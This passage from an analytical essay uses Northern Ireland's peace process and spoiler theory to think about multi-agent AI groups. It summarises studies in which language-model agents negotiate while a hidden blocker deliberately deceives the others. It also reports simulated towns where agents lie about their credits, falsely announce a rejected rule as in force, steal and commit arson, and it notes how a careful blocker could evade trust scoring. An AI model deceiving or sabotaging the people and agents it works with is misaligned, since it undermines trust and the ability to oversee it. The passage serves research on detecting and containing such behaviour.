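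Stedman argued that each kind needs different treatment. Concessions can win over a limited spoiler if the others can accept its aim. They encourage a greedy spoiler to demand more unless it also faces steady penalties for breaking the rules. A total spoiler exploits concessions, so the others have to defeat it or make the settlement work without it. In Mozambique, money and political recognition helped turn the rebel movement RENAMO into a party that contested elections. In Angola, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi joined a peace process but went back to war after losing the 1992 election.

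Northern Ireland's clearest total spoilers were small republican groups that rejected the agreement. One of them, the Real IRA, killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh in August 1998. The main parties united against the attack, and the settlement continued without the bombers. The DUP's boycotts were peaceful, so they weren't spoiling in Stedman's sense, but his categories still help to interpret them. A party that ends its boycott in exchange for a trade deal has behaved like a limited spoiler, or like a greedy one that has decided to stop for now.

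Many agents with fixed goals would resemble Stedman's greedy spoiler. Prover does when it keeps to an even split only until it gets the administrator's password. An agent that needs exactly 80 machines and has no use for more is closer to the limited type. Stedman thought a change of leader could change a spoiler's type. If an agent's goal is fixed, the others can change only what the agent stands to lose and what opportunities it has.

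### Which supports depended on people

The British and Irish governments, as outside guarantors, gave the agreement much of its strength. They helped write it, and the British government has suspended the institutions, passed laws for them and paid for their return. It pledged £235 million for public services to help restore Northern Ireland's government in 2024, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Chambré Weekly Bulletin 30/05/2026* (2026). The official note *PM meeting with First Minister Michelle O'Neill* (2026) records the Prime Minister's commitment to every part of the agreement when he met the parties in August 2026.

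AI agents could also have a guarantor, provided that it stayed stronger than they were. But a guarantor that rewards members for ending a boycott gives them a reason to start one. If Forecast loses five hours a night during a boycott and the operator usually offers it 60 extra hours after ten nights, Forecast gains a net ten hours by boycotting.

War-weariness came partly from evidence. By the 1990s, the IRA and the British army had both come to believe that neither could defeat the other. Agents with fixed goals could learn the same thing, and it would affect their choices in the same way until one of them got better hardware. But people also grow tired of burying friends and relatives, and many will accept a worse settlement to end the killing. An agent whose goal counts only lemmas would still fight whenever it expected to gain lemmas by fighting, however terrible the last fight was.

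Voters and leaders also changed. Paisley's decision to share office with McGuinness surprised people who had known him for decades. Alliance, which asks voters to look beyond the two communities, grew from eight seats in 2017 to 17 in 2022. Republican News cites government research in which more than a quarter of young people from Protestant backgrounds said they would like the chance to learn Irish. But the Institute for Government, a British research institute, argues in *Northern Ireland's "government in name only" is failing to deliver* that voters don't seem to punish the dominant parties for poor results.

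The promise of a later referendum depends on this capacity for change. Each side can accept it because populations shift, people change their minds, and nobody knows how the vote will go in 20 years. Suppose ten AI agents with fixed goals must decide whether to dissolve their group. Six oppose dissolution because they value the group for its own sake, and four want it. If nothing else changes, a vote in 20 years will also be six to four, so promising one gives the four no reason to cooperate now. The promise might help if the six cared only about machine-hours and could learn that they would get more of them separately, or if new members could join. Otherwise, the group would need an actual lottery to give the four any hope.

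The counting rules would carry over most easily. Double majorities, d'Hondt and the joint top office can work without goodwill, provided members can't ignore the results and do better by staying than by leaving. Autumn 2026 gives a rough idea of how a group might work with little else holding it together. The two leaders couldn't agree on a budget or attend events together, but the Assembly still passed laws that neither side had a strong reason to stop. The Journal's *'Important milestone' as Northern Ireland moves closer to fracking ban* reported one of these, a ban on fracking.

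## A group in which one member wants no agreement

A blocker gains most if the group fails to agree. One example is the agent that wants the computing cluster switched off to save electricity. Sinn Féin and the DUP differ from a blocker because each has, at times, preferred sharing office to having no government. No terms within the agreement can win a blocker over, so it resembles Stedman's total spoiler, but without the violence. If it also hides its aim, the others see only an agent that keeps finding fault with their proposals.

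### Five parties, one of them a blocker

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a series of negotiation games called TASMAN. In one game, a delivery company wants permits for kerbside freight depots in Chicago. It negotiates with the city's transport department, a privacy and neighbourhood coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. A language model plays each party. The parties negotiate over five issues with four options each, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible packages.

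Each party privately scores every package out of 100 and has a threshold equal to the value it places on no agreement. In the main set of games, the four honest parties have thresholds between 60 and 70. The aviation board's threshold is above 100, so it prefers no agreement to any package. Its instructions are to hide this and behave like an ordinary party with high standards.

In each round, one party proposes a package and the other four vote on it. A package passes with four of the five votes, and the proposer counts as a yes. If nothing passes in 15 rounds, the talks fail. Every game had between seven and ten packages that beat all four honest parties' thresholds, so the honest parties could always have passed one without the blocker.

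But they needed all four of their own votes to do it. Under a rule of four votes out of five, once the blocker votes no, any one of the honest parties can veto an agreement.

Some of the honest parties were hard bargainers, instructed to reject by default any package that barely beat their threshold, and the others were pragmatic. With two hard bargainers, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached agreement in 47% of games and Grok 4.1 Fast in 41.5%. With one, the rates were 36.5% and 45.5%, but those games also used different scores, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of removing a hard bargainer.

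### Finding the blocker

The same five parties played 20 games in a row. In some versions of the experiment, each agent gave every other party a trust score between 0 and 1 after each game. The scores started at 0.5, and the agents carried nothing else from one game to the next. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of producing them:

- Reputation count: the agent counts good and bad acts, and ordinary software turns the counts into a score.
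- Rubric: the agent works out five measures of behaviour, such as how often a party's no vote helped to defeat a package that failed by one vote, and combines them.
- Free-form: the agent chooses its own criteria.

The reputation count keeps two running totals, G for good acts and B for bad ones. After each game, the software reduces both totals by a tenth, then adds the fraction of good acts in that game to G and the fraction of bad acts to B. The trust score is (G + 1) / (G + B + 2). A party with three good acts and one bad one in the first game scores 1.75 / 3, or about 0.58.

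The agents identified the blocker quickly. By the fifth game with two hard bargainers, honest agents gave the blocker a lower score than anyone else in 82.5–100% of their assessments. The reputation count was the most dependable method, averaging about 90–95% over all 20 games. With free-form scoring, Gemini agents identified the blocker about 98% of the time, but Grok agents did so only 75% of the time when they had no advice on using the scores.

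Yet the scores alone did not significantly raise either model's rate of agreement. Sarker and colleagues then added instructions for using the scores, telling agents to doubt offers from parties they distrusted and to consider settling with parties they trusted. They also explained in the prompt that a package can survive only one rejection, so when a persistent blocker votes no, the proposer has to satisfy everyone else. In the games with one hard bargainer, Grok's rate of agreement rose to 68.5% with either the reputation count or free-form scores.

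The instructions were not enough without real information. Grok agreed in 49% of those games when every score was fixed at 0.5, and in 55.5% when the scores were random. Neither result was clearly different from the original 45.5%. In another test, agents that had received the instructions were given reputation scores taken from agents that had not. Agreement rose from 35.5% to 66%, so the scores from the uninstructed agents already contained enough information for much more frequent agreement.

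This is good evidence that Grok could follow advice about building a coalition, but the prompt contained much of the strategy. Gemini usually judged the other parties more accurately than Grok did but improved less. Its best result in the games with one hard bargainer was 52.5%, up from 36.5% without scores. Adding the instructions did not significantly change its agreement rate under any scoring method.

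### Honest parties that held out

In about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and two hard bargainers, the group came close to agreement. An honest party proposed a package that beat every honest party's threshold, but one hard bargainer joined the blocker in rejecting it. The same happened in up to 48% of Grok's failures.

The holdout had usually identified the blocker, but it noticed in only 0.8% of these cases that the blocker's no vote made the holdout's own vote decisive.

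One agent turned down a package worth 77 points because it hoped for one worth 92. If its threshold was, for example, 62, refusing made sense only if it had at least an even chance of getting the better package. Another thought that round 8 of 15 was far too early to settle. Some agents mistakenly assumed that a package would fail because the blocker would reject it, although one rejection couldn't defeat it.

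The hard bargainers acted as they did partly because of their prompt, which described them as having ended earlier talks with nothing better than their threshold rather than take the first bearable offer. This description gave them something closer to a fixed demand than to a fixed goal.

### Agreeing to bad deals

Other models had much less trouble reaching agreement. The table shows how they did with two hard bargainers and no trust scores:

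| Model | Games that ended in agreement | Agreements in which a party accepted less than its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0% | 0% |

DeepSeek's result shows that a group of language models can work around a hidden blocker without trust scores or special advice. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning agreed almost every time, but often to packages that left a party worse off than no deal would have. Its honest parties gained an average of 4.8 points a game over their thresholds. Gemini's honest parties gained an average of 8.6, even though more than half of their games ended with no deal and no gain.

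### Telling refusal from sabotage

Suppose a package gets three votes and fails. The blocker and an honest hard bargainer both voted no, and a yes from either would have passed it. The rubric's measure of blame can't distinguish the two votes, because the other parties don't know what the package was worth to the blocker or the bargainer.

When Gemini used the rubric, it ranked an honest party below the blocker in about 10% of comparisons. Only 27–30% of its votes on proposals from low-scoring parties were on the blocker's proposals, and most of the rest were on proposals from honest hard bargainers. GPT-5.4 Mini, a small model run without reasoning, did worse, ranking honest parties below the blocker in up to 24% of comparisons.

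Another weakness of free-form scoring was that both models gave the most weight to consistency, and a party that always says no is consistent. Under free-form scoring with instructions, Grok's hard bargainers gave the blocker an average score of 0.56, while its pragmatic agents gave it 0.31. Sarker and colleagues suggest that the hard bargainers treated steady refusal as a sign of reliability.

The reputation count used a better test. A party lost marks if it demanded one option, got it, and then rejected the package over something else without explaining why. It did not lose marks just for being firm or rejecting repeatedly. In the cluster, suppose the agent that wants to save electricity objects that the schedule leaves no night for maintenance, and the others clear Sunday night. If maintenance was the real problem, the agent can now accept, but if it wants the talks to fail, it needs a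 new objection, and after a few rounds the others can see the pattern. An honest agent can keep refusing without failing this test if it keeps to its conditions or explains why they have changed.

A careful blocker can still pass as a member that wants agreement. It could hold to a demand that the others can never meet. It could also vote yes whenever a package is going to fail anyway, a tactic hinted at in TASMAN's prompt to the blocker. Votes that could have changed the result are therefore better evidence of whether a member wants agreement.

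Sabotage seems hard to prove from the scores. Under the reputation count, the blocker's average score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to where it began, while honest parties' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. The agents identified the blocker mainly because the others had shown that they would cooperate. An honest party that never received an acceptable offer might also collect few good marks and stay near 0.5.

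For a single vote, the group may not need to know why a member refuses. If Archive's own machines give it 120 hours a night, it will reject any share of a 100-hour cluster, and the others should stop trying to win its vote, as they would with a blocker. The reason matters if the group is considering taking away Archive's vote or its place in the group.

### Stalemate with nothing at stake

Agents can fail to agree even when their interests don't conflict. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave agents a task in which none had a preferred result. Each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 started with a random number between 0 and 50. The group had up to 50 rounds to settle on any of these starting numbers, and the game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop.

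Even without blockers, the groups reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The larger of two small Qwen3 models succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller one 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. A few lines of code could have solved this version by having every agent adopt the lowest opening number.

Warning the larger model that there might be malicious agents lowered its success rate even when there were none, from 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention them to 59.1% when it did.

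The researchers then added between one and four blockers to groups of eight honest agents. The honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number, but the blockers often kept them from agreeing before time ran out. The blockers again had no veto, because the honest agents made up at least two-thirds of every group, enough to end the game with their votes alone.

Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models and one blocking strategy, with 25 runs for each arrangement. Stronger models might well do better when no agent is trying to block agreement. Still, the experiment gives a reason to leave simple coordination to ordinary software and use language models only where the agents have something to negotiate.

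### How many faulty members a group can survive

Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including lying. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that a group can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are Byzantine. A group with one Byzantine member therefore needs at least four members in total, and a group with two needs at least seven.

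Suppose three agents, Forecast, Prover and Archive, are choosing a maintenance night, and two matching votes decide it. Forecast votes for Monday and Prover for Tuesday. Archive tells Forecast that it has chosen Monday and tells Prover that it has chosen Tuesday, so each of them counts two votes for its own choice. Even if Forecast and Prover compare the answers they received, Prover can't tell whether Archive gave them different answers or Forecast is lying about what Archive told it.

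A group that decides by counting votes must have more than 3f members if f of them may be faulty. The faulty members may never vote, so a group of n members can't require more than n − f votes. Any two sets of n − f members share at least n − 2f members. To rule out two contradictory decisions, at least one of those shared members must be honest, since an honest member votes only one way. So n − 2f must be greater than f, which means n must be greater than 3f.

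The 1980 result assumes that messages arrive on time and that each member knows who sent them, but that no member can prove to another what a third one said. If members can sign messages with unforgeable signatures, Forecast and Prover can compare Archive's two signed votes and expose it, and the group can tolerate more faulty members. The result also assumes a fixed list of members. If a faulty agent can register copies of itself, the group may have ten faulty members instead of one.

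The theory assumes that honest members follow a common procedure and accept whatever it produces. TASMAN's groups were within the limit, with five members and one blocker, and everyone could see the same votes. They still failed to agree, because an honest party may reject a package it doesn't like. The limit shows when honest members who follow the procedure can be sure of reaching the same decision, but it doesn't address whether they want to agree.

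### Ten agents in a town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran groups for much longer, simulating five towns for 15 days each. Every town had ten agents and the same roles and rules. The agents could work, trade, publish, steal and burn down buildings. They needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out.

Every town started with the same five-article constitution, which the agents could amend. They could also vote to punish or remove a member. A proposal needed the support of 70% of all the agents, and its author counted as a yes, so in a town of ten, the author and six others could pass it.

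| Models in the town | Agents alive at the end | Articles added | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | Regular, with some dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | A few proposals before the town collapsed |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | Proposals, but no votes |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | 15 | The most votes of any town, close to 55% in favour |

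No agent had instructions to prevent agreement, so these towns don't test how such an agent affects a group. They do show other ways a group can fail to agree. In the GPT-5-mini town, not voting had the same effect as voting no, so a proposal could fail without anyone opposing it. All ten agents died within a week, according to Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own account of the project.

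The Claude town recorded no violence, theft or arson. But 98% of its votes were in favour, so it provides little evidence of how a group treats a dissenter. Its agents also told the most verified lies. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits while falsely claiming to have none.

Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, were responsible for 216 of the 237 violations that Akkil and colleagues counted in the mixed town. Emergence AI gives a total of 352 crimes, so the exact number is uncertain. Flora also announced that a new article was in force, although the town had rejected it. The software kept an official record of every vote, so the other agents could check the claim. Without that record, they could have split over whether to obey the article.

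The other agents in a town seemed to affect how an agent behaved. Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Kade, an agent running on Claude, had no recorded violations in the Claude town. In the mixed town, it threatened Flora once and stole from it twice after Flora had burned Kade's home. A trust score that an agent earns in one group may therefore be a poor guide to how it will act in another.

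These figures come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs with cheaper models followed the same general pattern, but they don't claim to rank the developers.

### A threshold that the blocker cannot defeat

If a group of n members may contain f blockers, the highest threshold that the blockers can't defeat alone is n − f votes. TASMAN's rule of four votes out of five is this threshold for a group with one blocker. When the blocker refuses, a deal needs the votes of all four other members. This protects honest dissenters well, but it also lets a single holdout, together with the blocker, stop a deal.

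Requiring three votes would have prevented this, but three members could then outvote an honest dissenter and leave it worse off than under its fallback, just as Forecast and Prover could outvote Archive.

A ban on such deals would give the blocker a veto unless the group could check what each member claimed its fallback was.

Thresholds also need attention when the membership changes. If the mixed town counted only living agents, any one of its last three survivors could have blocked a proposal after the other seven died. Two votes out of three is 67%, which is below the threshold.

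### Less weight for distrusted members

A group could instead weight each vote by the member's trust score. Suppose the four honest agents have scores of 0.8, the blocker has 0.4, and a proposal needs 65% of the total weight. If votes counted equally, four of the five agents would have to agree. With weighted votes, three honest agents hold 2.4 of the total 3.6, or 67%, so they can pass a proposal even if the blocker and the fourth honest agent both oppose it.

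In this case, the member that wants no agreement loses its veto even though everyone trusts it. Reducing its voting weight makes it easier for the others to outvote any dissenter.

A dissenter's own weight may also fall. Under the rubric and free-form methods, each new score is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the latest assessment. If an honest agent with a score of 0.8 refuses three deals and is assessed at 0.2 each time, its score falls to 0.62, 0.49 and then 0.41. It then has about half its original influence, perhaps when the others propose something that would seriously harm it.

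Sarker and colleagues used scores only to advise the agents and did not test weighted votes. Even so, the scores affected how agents treated a proposer. Agents accepted 46–58% of the offers that beat their threshold when they trusted the proposer, and 19–42% when they distrusted it. An honest party with an undeservedly low score would therefore find it harder to pass a good proposal.

Formal weights would also give agents a reason to misreport. An agent with a fixed goal would give low scores to anyone likely to vote against it, and the blocker would give low scores to the best negotiators.

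### Exclusion

Removing a member solves the voting problem if that member is the blocker. The agents in TASMAN usually ranked the blocker last, but they would have to rank someone last even in a group with no blocker. Each game had exactly one blocker, so the study can't show how often agents would accuse an honest member in a group that had none.

False accusations could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 agents are blockers, and a test identifies 90% of them but also flags 10% of the honest agents. The test flags 45 blockers and 95 honest agents, so about two-thirds of the agents the groups exclude are honest.

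The remaining members may not mind excluding an honest dissenter. If five agents split 100 hours equally, each gets 20. Excluding one raises the others' shares to 25, whether or not the excluded agent wanted to prevent agreement. Agents that care only about hours would vote to exclude an honest dissenter if they could do so without losing anything it contributed.

Exclusion also harms the dissenter more than losing a vote does. An excluded agent loses its share, its chance to object next time, and its chance to show that the group was wrong. In the simulated towns, removal meant deletion. Emergence AI describes Mira casting the deciding vote for its own removal, after which the town could not learn whether Mira would have behaved better. An agent suspended for five nights would lose 100 hours, at 20 hours a night, but it could come back. A blocker could also come back, though the others would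 then have a longer record to judge it by.

The mildest method has the best evidence. Grok's improvement in TASMAN came from agents that kept equal votes, excluded nobody and used what they knew to decide whose support to seek. Proposers with instructions designed 41–52% of the examined proposals to pass without the distrusted party, compared with at most 13% for proposers without scores. An honest member that the others wrongly distrusted would have received worse offers but kept its vote.

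### When failure rewards the blocker

Outvoting a blocker doesn't change its goal. TASMAN's software put every agreement into effect, so the blocker had no further chance to interfere. But if the electricity-saving agent controls the power switch, it can still turn the cluster off after any vote. The others then need a way to make turning it off worse for that agent than complying, as with Archive's control of the disks.

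The operators could also change what happens when talks fail. The agent gains from failure only because they switch the cluster off when there is no agreement. If they ran the previous night's schedule instead, blocking the talks would save no electricity. The agent would then have a reason to bargain, perhaps by offering its vote in exchange for shutting the cluster down an hour earlier.

The default becomes every member's new fallback, so it needs to be chosen carefully. If the previous night's schedule gave Forecast 60 hours and any likely deal would give it 50, Forecast would become the member that does better if the talks fail.
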